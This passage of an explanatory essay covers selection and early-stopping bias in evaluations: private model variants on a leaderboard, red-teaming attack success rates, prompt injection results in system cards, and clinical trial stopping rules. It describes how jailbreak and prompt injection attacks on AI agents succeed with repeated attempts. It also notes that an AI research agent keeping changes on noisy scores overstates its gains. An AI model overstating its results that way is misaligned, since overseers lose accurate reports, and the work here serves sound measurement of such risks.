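The second explanation can account for nearly all of it. The software estimates the average success rate on the questions in the test, but the simulation compared its intervals with the rate across all possible questions. In this simulation, the random answers and the random choice of questions contributed equally to the error. An interval that accounts only for the random answers is too narrow by a factor of 1.4, which would lower its coverage from 94% to about 82%. The intervals may therefore be sound for a fixed set of questions,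 but they are too narrow for a claim about the model's general ability, especially if the run stopped before reaching every question.

### Private variants on a public leaderboard

On Chatbot Arena, people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some developers had tested many versions privately and published only one. Meta had tested 27 versions on the main leaderboard before releasing Llama 4, and 16 more on a leaderboard for image tasks.

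If N versions are equally good and their scores have a standard error of σ, the best score exceeds the true value by m × σ on average. The multiplier m is the expected maximum of N standard normal variables:

| Versions tested | 2 | 10 | 27 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m | 0.56 | 1.54 | 2.00 | 2.25 |

Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena, the organisation that runs the leaderboard, replied that the two confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was within the expected noise. That is correct, but noise alone makes the higher of two identical models' scores too high on average. The intervals extended about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of nearly 11 points. At that level, the best of 27 identical copies would score about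 21 points too high on average.

Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain from private testing, which their paper puts at about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical reply, objects that the result depends entirely on how much the simulated versions are assumed to vary. The two figures do imply very different standard deviations, 65 and 27 points. Arena simulated identical versions and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. This is plausible, since a rough calculation gives 14 points if every vote is decisive, and ties would reduce that. The submitted copies had wider intervals, which suggests they had fewer votes.

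Arena's better objection is that the versions may really differ, in which case choosing the best one is useful. Let τ be the standard deviation of their true scores. The best observed score then exceeds the average version's true score by m × √(σ² + τ²), but only part of this is error:

m × σ² / √(σ² + τ²).

Suppose a developer tests 27 versions whose true scores have a standard deviation of τ = 20 points, and measurement noise has a standard deviation of σ = 10. The winner's score will be about 45 points above the average version, with 36 points from a real advantage and 9 from luck. If the versions were identical, the gain would be only 20 points, all from luck. A large gain from private testing is therefore not evidence of a large bias in the published score.

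Private testing can still make comparisons between developers unfair. A developer that tests several versions can use people's votes to find its best one, and may then outrank a developer whose models are better on average but who submits only one. Singh and colleagues did not have the private versions' scores, so they could not measure how much selection had inflated the score of any real release. Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own platform.

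New votes after release gradually dilute the bias. Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes. If a score is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes and Arena weights old and new votes equally, another 2,000 would reduce the error to about 7 points. Calculating the score from only the new votes would remove the bias.

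### Changes kept because the score went up

An AI research agent selects in a similar way when it changes a program, runs a test, and keeps the change if the score rises. Suppose the test has a standard error of 2 points and the agent tries 20 changes, none of which has any effect. If it compares each new score with the best so far, its final record is the highest of 21 scores and will be about 3.8 points too high on average. The agent will then usually reject a change that truly adds 2 points, because the new score has to beat this inflated record.

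If the agent instead retests both the old and new versions for each change and adds up the gains it keeps, the overestimate is much larger. It will keep about half of the 20 useless changes, with an apparent gain of about 2.3 points each, for a total of about 23 points. A fresh test of the final program would show no gain. These figures are calculations, and real agents may overstate their gains less if their tests are less noisy or they repeat them before keeping a change.

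Companies that test changes to online products face the winner's curse when they add up the gains from every feature they launch. Large-scale replication would overcome it, but *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) calls that "prohibitively expensive". *MUSE* (2025) describes earlier work by Lee and Shen, who studied how adding up only the significant experiments inflates the total and proposed a correction.

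A company can check its total with a holdout group, a random set of users who do not receive any of the launched features. Comparing them with everyone else measures the combined effect without relying on the results that led to the launches. The size of the expected gap depends on how much the features' true effects vary. If these effects are normally distributed around zero, with standard deviation τ, and each experiment has a standard error of σ, the holdout comparison should show this share of the claimed total:

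τ² / (τ² + σ²).

When τ and σ are equal, half of the claimed gain is real. *Valuing Winners* (2026) describes a company whose existing product is already well optimised, so most new ideas have no effect. If τ is half of σ there, the holdout group would show only a fifth of the claimed gain. The formula assumes that the features' effects add up and do not fade, so a real holdout result could also be disappointing if either assumption is wrong.

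### What agent evaluations report

Averages, success counts and best results can give very different impressions of the same runs. NIST, the US standards agency, tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 ten times on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. The model completed the attack once but reached only step 17 on average. Reporting only the best run would have given it a score of 32 out of 32. AISI reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps.

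AISI's results for some other models combine 15 runs of up to 10 million tokens (units of text) with 5 runs of up to 100 million. If evaluators picked 5 of the 15 runs at random to extend, the average would stay unbiased, but if they picked the 5 that had got furthest, the longer runs would start about one standard deviation above the average of all 15.

In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a security company reports that the model solved 20 of 22 short hacking challenges "at least once". The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

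1 − (1 − p)^k,

so a model with a 20% chance per attempt has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. This is a reasonable measure of what an attacker could achieve with ten attempts, but it is not an estimate of how often the model succeeds. It also requires k to be fixed in advance. An evaluator who keeps trying until the model succeeds will eventually record a success on every challenge it has any chance of solving.

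## What happens to attack success rates when red-teaming stops on a streak?

Red-teaming means trying to make an AI system misbehave to find its weaknesses. Testers usually summarise a campaign, a series of attempts against one target, by its attack success rate, which here means the share of attempts that succeed unless another unit is stated. A tester who wants to show that a system is vulnerable may stop at the first success, which makes the system look weaker than it is. A developer who wants to show that it is safe may stop after a run of failures, which makes it look stronger. The sizes of both biases below are calculated, because no study seems to have measured how often real campaigns stop in these ways.

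### Stopping at the first success

Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. The tester stops at the first success and reports "1 success in N attempts", a rate of 1/N. The first success comes on attempt n with probability p(1 − p)^(n−1), so the average reported rate is

Σ (1/n) × p(1 − p)^(n−1) = p/(1 − p) × Σ (1 − p)^n / n = −p ln(p) / (1 − p).

The last step uses the standard series −ln(1 − x) = x + x²/2 + x³/3 + …, with x = 1 − p. At p = 50% the formula gives 69.3%, the expected share of girls in a single family that stops at its first girl.

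| True rate | Average report | Median report | Average divided by true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25.6% | 14.3% | 2.6 |
| 1% | 4.7% | 1.4% | 4.7 |
| 0.1% | 0.69% | 0.14% | 6.9 |

At a true rate of 1%, a few very lucky campaigns pull the average reported rate far above the median. One campaign in a hundred succeeds on its first attempt and reports 100%, which alone adds a percentage point to the average. Fewer than 10% of campaigns succeed within ten attempts, but they contribute 2.9 of the 4.7 percentage points in the average. Unlucky campaigns cannot offset them, because even a tester who needs 300 attempts reports 0.33%, only two thirds of a point below the true rate.

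A limit on attempts has little effect on the average estimate. If testers give up after 100 attempts, 37% of campaigns end without a success and are recorded as 0%, but the average over all campaigns is still 4.4%. If the testers publish only the campaigns that succeeded, the average rises to 7.0%.

### Continuing to a fixed number of successes

The remedy is older than computing. *Inverse Statistical Variates* (1945), a note in *Nature*, describes a way of counting blood cells in which the observer stops after recording a fixed number of them. Haldane (1945), in *On a method of estimating frequencies*, proved that someone who continues to r successes, with r at least 2, gets an unbiased estimate from

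(r − 1) / (N − 1).

The stopping rule guarantees that the last attempt is a success, so the formula leaves that attempt out of both counts. To check that this removes exactly the right amount, start with the probability that success number r comes on attempt n:

C(n − 1, r − 1) × p^r × (1 − p)^(n−r).

Multiplying by (r − 1)/(n − 1) turns C(n − 1, r − 1) into C(n − 2, r − 2). The result is p times the probability that success number r − 1 comes on attempt n − 1. Those probabilities add up to 1 over all n, so the average estimate is p.

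When a campaign stops at its first success, the only unbiased estimate of the attack success rate is 100% if the first attempt works and 0% otherwise, which ignores everything the tester learned after that attempt. Stopping at the second success also allows an unbiased estimate, but a very noisy one. At a true rate of 1%, its standard deviation is 1.9 percentage points, and half of all campaigns would report 0.6% or less.

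Mendo and Hernando (2008), in *Estimation of a probability with optimum guaranteed confidence in inverse binomial sampling*, bound this noise. For r of 3 or more, the mean squared error divided by p² is below 1/(r − 2), whatever the true rate. Eleven successes therefore keep the root mean squared error below a third of the true rate. The expected number of attempts is r/p, so this takes about 1,100 attempts when the true rate is 1%. Mendo and Hernando also show that 17 successes guarantee, with 90% confidence, an estimate within a factor of 1.5 of the truth. Their formula for this estimate differs slightly from Haldane's, and no other formula can give the same guarantee with fewer successes.

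Testers who keep going until they reach a fixed number of successes, r, and then report r/N, where N is the number of attempts, still overestimate the attack success rate on average. *Inverse Sampling for Nonasymptotic Sequential Estimation of Bounded Variable Means* (2007) states that this bias "may be considerable" when r is small. If the true rate is 1%, the average reported rate is 1.9% when testers stop at two successes and 1.1% when they stop at ten.

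Pooling also works if many testers have already stopped at their first success. With a true rate of 1%, a thousand such campaigns record 1,000 successes in about 100,000 attempts, and by Wald's identity, expected successes divided by expected attempts is exactly the true rate. Ten campaigns that each stop at one success are statistically the same as one campaign that stops at ten, so Haldane's formula can remove the small remaining bias from their totals. When campaigns also have a budget limit, the pool must include those that found nothing.

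Pooling attempts across targets can be misleading when some targets are harder than others, as it can with benchmark questions. If attacks succeed on 10% of attempts against half the targets and 1% against the other half, the average success rate is 5.5%. But if each campaign stops at its first success, the pooled data will average 2 successes per 110 attempts, or 1.8%. Continuing to at least two successes on each target and averaging the Haldane estimates avoids this bias.

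### Stopping after a clean run

A system that gives way on 2% of attempts will survive 50 independent attempts 36% of the time, since 0.98^50 = 0.36. A clean run of 50 is therefore weak evidence of safety, even if the tester fixed the number in advance. The 95% upper limit on p after n failures and no successes is the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

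If none of 50 attempts succeeds, the 95% upper confidence limit on the attack success rate is 5.8%. The approximation 3/n, where n is the number of attempts, gives 6%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 attempts without a success, and lowering it to 0.1% takes almost 3,000, which is why Pilditch's software is slower to stop when the measured rate is near zero.

This limit assumes a fixed number of attempts. If the tester can instead continue until 50 attempts in a row have failed, the campaign always ends with 50 failures. A system with a true attack success rate of 2% reaches that point after 87 attempts on average. One with a rate of 10% takes about 1,930 attempts, of which about 193 succeed. A reader who sees only the final 50 attempts would calculate the same 5.8% limit for both systems, which would always be too low for the second.

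The full record is much more informative, since 193 successes in 1,930 attempts clearly indicate a rate near 10%. But it still tends to underestimate the attack success rate when the campaign is short. For the system with a true rate of 2%, the share of successes over the whole campaign averages about 1.5%, because every campaign must end with 50 failures.

### Systems that change and attackers who learn

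A developer can reasonably ignore earlier successful attacks if engineers fixed the weakness after each one, because those attempts tested a system that no longer exists. But a fix may block only the input that succeeded, and each new round of testing is another chance to pass by luck. Suppose the true attack success rate is 2%, the fixes don't change it, and the system passes a round if all 50 attempts fail. It has a 36% chance of passing the first round, a 74% chance of passing within three rounds, and a 90% chance within five.

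Requiring a longer streak of clean attempts can compensate for the extra rounds. Suppose the developer allows up to five rounds and wants at most a 5% chance of passing any version whose true rate is 5.8% or more. Each round then needs a streak of 77 instead of 50.

When attackers learn, p rises during the campaign. Fifty straight failures then give an upper bound on the average chance of success over those 50 attempts, but later attempts may succeed much more often. Suppose an attacker's chance of success is 0.1% on the first attempt and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each attempt. The first 50 attempts all fail in 27% of campaigns, yet by attempt 200 the chance of success is 20%.

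Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts at prompt injection failed. Prompt injection hides malicious instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. If every attempt had the same chance of success, 6,000 failures would put the upper limit on that chance at 0.05%. Willison still advises against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through. The limit doesn't cover that risk because it applies only to attempts like those already made.

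Haldane's estimate is also unreliable when the attacker learns. If an attacker fails 99 times, succeeds on attempt 100 and succeeds again with the same input on attempt 101, the formula gives a success rate of 1/100, or 1%, even though the next attempt would probably succeed too. For an attacker like this, the number of attempts before the first success is more useful than any single rate.

### One attempt or the best of many

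Testers can avoid part of the stopping problem by reporting the share of targets they break at least once within a fixed number of attempts, k. Stopping at the first success does not bias this measure, because later attempts cannot change whether a target counts as broken. Two such rates are comparable only if both use the same k.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89% and another 31%. The first score was effectively the share of requests for which at least one of 392 answers was judged harmful, while the second counted a single answer per request. If each answer to a request has a 1% chance of being judged harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will be. Chouldechova and her colleagues liken the mismatch to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment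 with three-year survival under another.

They also tested repetition by itself. When they put 160 unmodified requests to an older Llama model 50 times each, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In the study that had compiled those requests, the best purpose-built method scored 88% on the same model. The two figures come from different judges (the people or programs that decide whether an answer counts as harmful), so the gap is only approximate, but it suggests that the method did little better than repetition.

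Errors by the judge accumulate in the same way. If a system never misbehaves but the judge wrongly marks 1% of its answers as harmful, the chance of at least one recorded success in 200 attempts is 87%. Judge errors can also distort comparisons of per-attempt success rates between systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both misbehave half the time, and the judge is right on 80% of answers from each. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge's mix of false positives and false negatives differs between the two systems.

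"Success at k attempts" usually means that at least one of k attempts succeeds, but *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as successful only if all k do. With a 50% chance of success per attempt and k = 10, the usual definition gives 99.9% and the stricter one gives 0.1%.

The rate at one attempt does not determine the rate at many, because some requests are much easier to get through than others. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this variation with a Beta distribution. For large N, the share of requests that succeed at least once is then approximately

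1 − C × N^(−α),

where C is a constant and α is smaller when more requests are nearly immune. If α is 0.4, ten times as many attempts reduce the share that still resists by a factor of 2.5. Two attack methods can therefore change places. In one of their tests, the method that was weaker on a single attempt had overtaken the other by 15 attempts. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000, with an average error that their paper puts at 1.25 points in one place and 1.66 in another. The simpler baseline was off by 12 points.

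### What system cards disclose about attempts

A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 gives both the share of attack attempts that succeeded and the number of test scenarios with at least one success. The earlier card for Claude Opus 4.5 gives attack success rates for 1 and 200 attempts. The table shows prompt injection results without added safeguards, for models that reason at length before acting. The last column shows the calculated number of scenarios that would have had at least one success if every attempt had the same chance of succeeding.

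| Test | Attempts per scenario | Success per attempt | Scenarios with a success | Expected with equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, coding | 200 | 0.3% | 10% | 45% |
| Opus 5, coding | 200 | 0.56% | 33% (13 of 40) | 67% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 7% (1 of 14) | 66% |
| Opus 5, browser use | 10 | 3.70% | 9% (11 of 129) | 31% |

In every test, successes were concentrated in a few scenarios. For computer use, 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in one scenario. The success rate there was 7.5%, while all 200 attempts failed in each of the other 13 scenarios. An attacker facing that one scenario would succeed far more often than the 0.54% average.

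The Opus 5 card gives enough detail to rule out the first-success bias. It counts 2,800 attempts in the computer-use test, exactly 14 times 200, so the attempts continued after a success. The Opus 4.5 card states the number of attempts but not whether they stopped at the first success. This matters because its single-attempt rate of 0.3% must be an average over many attempts. The percentages fit a test of 40 scenarios, and one attempt at each could not produce that rate.

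The coding attacker in the Opus 5 test had learned from earlier models, which may partly explain its low success rate against the new one. But Anthropic notes that real attackers usually cannot practise on the exact target, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely.

Opus 4.5 was also tested on a separate benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63.0% for a hundred. If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance of success, the last figure would be 99%. A simple mixture fits all three results closely if each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success against 63% of targets and no chance against the rest. Under that mixture, the success rate would stay at 63% however long the attacker continued, but extending the last two results with a power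 law like the one Feng and colleagues use gives about 79% at 1,000 attempts. Testing at three values of k is much more informative than testing at one, but it cannot establish how often an attacker would succeed with more attempts.

In a 2026 comparison of four companies' safety documents, VentureBeat found that only Anthropic showed how attack success rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

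When these cards report no successful attacks, the result needs the same care as any other run of failures. With its strongest safeguards on, Opus 5 withstood ten attempts in each of 129 browser scenarios. Treating all 1,290 attempts as independent gives an upper limit of 0.23% on the success rate per attempt. But successes in the other tests were heavily clustered, so counting scenarios is safer. With no successes in 129 scenarios, up to 2.3% of similar scenarios could still allow a successful attack within ten attempts.

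Neither limit applies outside the setting that was tested. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attack attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a coding test without added safeguards. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attacks succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time.

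## What should be planned and reported when an experiment may stop early?

Before an experiment begins, investigators should decide when they may stop it and how they will estimate the effect if they do. They should publish both decisions with the result. Drug regulators already ask for this, but very few trials that stop early report an estimate adjusted for the early stop. Unlike trial investigators, AI evaluators can usually run new tasks after the stop and base the estimate on those alone.

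### What regulators and journals ask for

In its 2019 guidance, quoted in *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II*, the FDA wrote that methods for reducing bias "should be prospectively planned and used for reporting results when they are available". Regulators and drug companies are now drafting a more detailed international guideline through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Under the draft, FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), companies should plan an estimate and a confidence interval that allow for the interim looks, and check the estimate's bias, variability and mean squared error. Where there is a trade-off between bias and variance, regulators expect "limited to no bias" in the main estimate.

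When a trial stops at the first look, the median-unbiased estimate equals the naive one, so investigators can meet that expectation without changing the estimate they report. The draft does not distinguish conditional from unconditional bias, so a trial could comply and still report an estimate that is far too high for trials that stop at that stage.

Other recommendations in the draft should help readers more. Because patients' results keep arriving while a monitoring board reviews the interim data, companies should report both the interim result and the result from all available data. If the two differ enough to affect the balance of benefits and risks, the company should look for the reason. The draft also discourages very early interim analyses because a short trial reveals little about safety.

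E20 covers only changes that investigators planned in advance, not improvised stops. But about a third of the truncated trials in the survey by Montori and colleagues stopped without relying on a formal boundary.

The ICH assembly released E20 for consultation in June 2025. At its meeting a year later, it adopted an annex on good clinical practice, according to *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*, a notice from the Swiss regulator Swissmedic. Eglovitch (2026), in *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines*, did not report progress on E20 at that meeting. The assembly scheduled its next meeting for November 2026. Existing regional guidance, including the FDA's, remains valid until the ICH agrees on a final version.

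Medical journals rely on CONSORT, a checklist for reports of randomized trials. The checklist in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* covers where to find the protocol and analysis plan, any important changes after the trial began, the interim analyses and stopping guidelines, why the trial ended, possible sources of bias, and the estimated effect with its precision. It does not include an estimate adjusted for early stopping, because CONSORT does not prescribe statistical methods. An extension for adaptive trials also recommends that investigators discuss how naive estimates might mislead.

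### What trials report

Few trials follow the FDA's advice. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* describes a review of 68 trials with planned interim analyses in leading medical journals. Of the 46 that stopped early, three disclosed a correction for bias. A later review of 19 cancer trials that had stopped early found no corrections.

The figure of three in 46 somewhat overstates the neglect, because 28 of those trials stopped for futility and only ten for benefit. When a trial stops for futility, nobody claims that the treatment works, so an error in the estimate matters less, though it can still distort a later meta-analysis. But adjustment is also rare in more complicated designs. Robertson and his co-authors searched for trials that dropped treatments, shifted patients towards the better treatment or narrowed the group of patients partway through. Of the 42 they found with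 results, two reported an adjusted estimate. They also cite a review of economic analyses based on trials with interim looks, and none of those analyses made an adjustment.

Planning an adjustment need not be difficult. Before the TAO trial of otamixaban, a drug for acute coronary syndromes, the investigators compared the naive and median-unbiased estimates in simulations. The median-unbiased estimate was consistently less biased, and its mean squared error was not noticeably higher, so they proposed using it for the trial.

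### Why investigators seldom adjust

Asikanius and colleagues say naive estimates are still used mainly because there is no agreed alternative. Regulators have encouraged adjustment for years without naming a method. Statisticians also add to the confusion by using "adjusted confidence interval" in several senses.

Reporting is also harder when one outcome crosses its stopping boundary and another doesn't. Asikanius and her co-authors construct a fictional cancer trial in which the treatment's effect on disease progression crosses its boundary at the first look, but its effect on survival does not. The hazard ratio for death is 0.67, with an ordinary 95% interval from 0.47 to 0.96. A doctor who saw that interval might conclude that the drug extends life. But the p-value is 0.03, far above the 0.006 required at that look, and the investigators will test survival again later. The usual adjusted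 estimates can't be calculated yet because they require a final decision. Asikanius and her co-authors prefer the repeated confidence interval, which runs from 0.39 to 1.16 and so doesn't exclude harm. They also suggest that investigators might choose a simpler design if it would give them estimates they can defend.

Because statisticians disagree about which estimation method is best, investigators should choose one in advance rather than report only the naive estimate. In the MUSEC trial, different methods gave estimates from 11.4 to 19.1 percentage points, so an investigator who chose after seeing the data could have made the drug look much more or less effective. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* recommends naming one adjusted estimate as primary, reporting it beside the naive one, and treating any others as supplementary.

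### The ethics of stopping and continuing

The argument for stopping a trial early is that investigators have a duty to the patients in it. If one treatment clearly saves lives, some of the additional patients assigned to the other will die when they could have been saved. Mueller, Montori and colleagues (2007), in *Ethical issues in stopping randomized trials early because of apparent benefit*, argue that investigators also have duties to everyone who will later rely on the result. An inflated estimate fails the requirement that research be scientifically valid. If doctors and guideline panels use it, patients may accept risks for a benefit much smaller than they were told.

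Suppose a drug truly cuts deaths from 10% to 8%, but the interim result suggests a cut to 5%. Continuing the trial with another 1,000 patients, half of them on the old treatment, would lead to about ten more deaths than giving them all the new drug. Suppose also that 50,000 patients a year have the disease, and that a rival drug would reduce deaths to 7%. If doctors choose the new drug over the rival because of the inflated estimate, about 500 more patients will die each year. If no rival exists, the inflated estimate does little harm, but waiting six months for more data would lead to about 500 more deaths among patients outside the trial.

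Future patients can lose out whether a trial stops early or continues. An exaggerated estimate does the most harm when a doctor must weigh the treatment against a good alternative, a serious side effect or a high price. The case for stopping early is strongest when the outcome being measured is death, no other treatment works and the new one is already known to be safe.

Mueller and colleagues recommend waiting until a large number of events has occurred, and then continuing to recruit to see whether the benefit persists. Waiting is easier to defend, because if investigators set a minimum number of events before the trial and nobody compares the groups until then, nobody knowingly assigns a patient to the worse treatment. Continuing to recruit after a convincing result is much harder to justify, because the board would be allowing new patients to be assigned at random despite having strong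 evidence about which treatment is better. Following the existing patients for longer avoids that problem, though it gives less information than new patients would.

This conflict hardly arises in most AI evaluations, because running another hundred tasks takes time and money but harms nobody. If an agent starts to damage a live system, for example, the evaluator should however stop at once and estimate the success rate later in a safer setting.

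### A procedure for AI evaluations

The procedure below is an inference from the statistics and from medical practice, not a result of experiments on evaluators.

The evaluator first writes down and dates the stopping rule. It should include the planned number of tasks, when she will check the results, what result would end the run, how she will treat crashes and timeouts, and which estimate she will report. She then shuffles the tasks so that the early results don't cover only the easy ones.

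She should also hide the running score from anyone who can change the system under test. The FDA draft recommends hiding interim results from companies and investigators because knowing them can subtly alter how people run a trial. A developer who sees a poor score halfway through an evaluation can rewrite the agent's instructions, and the remaining tasks would then test a different agent.

A minimum sample size limits how much a lucky start can inflate the estimate. Suppose the rule allows one early look and stops the run if the score is at least two standard errors above 50%. If an agent's true success rate is 50%, runs stopped after 40 tasks overstate it by about 19 percentage points on average. The average overstatement falls to about 11 points for runs stopped after 100 tasks and about 6 points after 400.

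The evaluator should log every run, including those she abandons, with the model version, the settings and the reason the run ended. If she tries the ten-then-twenty test five times on an agent that succeeds half the time, there is a 25% chance that at least one run stops early with 8 or more successes. That run would look impressive only if she reported it without the other four.

Finally, if a second run is practical, she should use the first run only to decide whether to stop, and estimate the success rate from a fresh run whose size she fixes in advance. Luck in the first run cannot affect the second, so the new estimate is unbiased even if she stopped the first on a hunch, without a written rule. Using a fresh run also avoids the distortion that a lucky stop can cause in other measurements, such as the cost per solved task.

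Clinical trials can seldom justify discarding data in this way. In MUSEC, an estimate using only patients from after the interim look had about twice the standard error of the estimate using all patients, and *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* calls discarding the earlier patients inefficient and potentially unethical. Discarding test tasks from an evaluation does not raise the same ethical concern.

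### After 8 of 10: a run of 100 new tasks

Suppose an evaluator using the ten-then-twenty rule stops with 8 successes in 10, then runs 100 new tasks and gets 55 successes. The new run alone gives 55.0%. Pooling both runs gives 63 of 110, or 57.3%.

We can compare the two methods by averaging over all the runs that stop early (with 8, 9 or 10 successes) and are followed by 100 new tasks. All figures except the true rates are in percentage points.

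| True rate | Bias, new run | Bias, pooled | Standard deviation, new run | Standard deviation, pooled | Root mean squared error, new run | Root mean squared error, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | +2.9 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 0 | +2.1 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 70% | 0 | +1.3 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| 80% | 0 | +0.6 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 |

When an agent with a true rate of 50% stops early, its first ten tasks average 8.21 successes and the next hundred average 50, so the pooled score averages 58.21/110, or 52.9%. Pooling reduces the scatter because it uses ten more tasks and the first score can only be 8, 9 or 10. For weaker agents, the added bias outweighs this gain. For agents with a true rate of 70% or 80%, an early stop requires little luck, so pooling is slightly more accurate.

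The new run is the better headline figure. It is right on average whatever the true rate, and using it loses little precision because the differences in total error are small. The evaluator can report the first ten tasks separately so nobody mistakes them for part of the estimate.

The choice between pooling the runs and using only the fresh one matters more when the first run is large. Suppose the evaluation stops if a first run of 100 tasks scores 60% or more, and the fresh run has another 100 tasks. At a true rate of 50%, pooling raises the root mean squared error from 5.0 percentage points to about 6.3. At a true rate of 65%, it lowers the error from 4.8 to about 3.1. An evaluator who needs to keep the results from the first 100 tasks could instead pool the runs and apply a correction she chose beforehand, if she followed a definite stopping rule.

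If the aim is to find a model's score on exactly the questions in a fixed benchmark, the evaluator should instead finish the benchmark and count every question. Suppose a benchmark has 110 questions and the model, which always gives the same answers, gets 55 right. If it gets 8 of the first 10 right, it gets only 47 of the other 100 right, and reporting only those 100 would give 47% rather than the correct 50%.

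A fresh run also loses its advantage if she publishes it only when she likes the result, so she has to commit to publishing the new score before she sees it. If she can't do a fresh run, she can set a larger minimum sample, stop once the estimate reaches a chosen precision, or report an adjusted estimate beside the naive one.

### What to look for in a published result

- The planned size, the actual size, and the reason the experiment ended.
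- The stopping rule, when the investigators wrote it, and how many times they looked, including informal looks.
- The number of events or successes at the stop. For common preventive drugs, Liu and Garrison's simulation suggests particular caution below about 250 events.
- How far the result lay beyond the boundary. Estimates are least reliable just past it.
- An adjusted estimate beside the naive one, with the method named and a statement of whether the investigators chose it in advance.
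- Any data collected after the decision to stop, reported separately as well as in the total.
- For an AI system, the number of runs, versions and attempts behind the score, including unfinished and unpublished ones.
- A fresh run of fixed size, with a commitment to publish it that predates the result.
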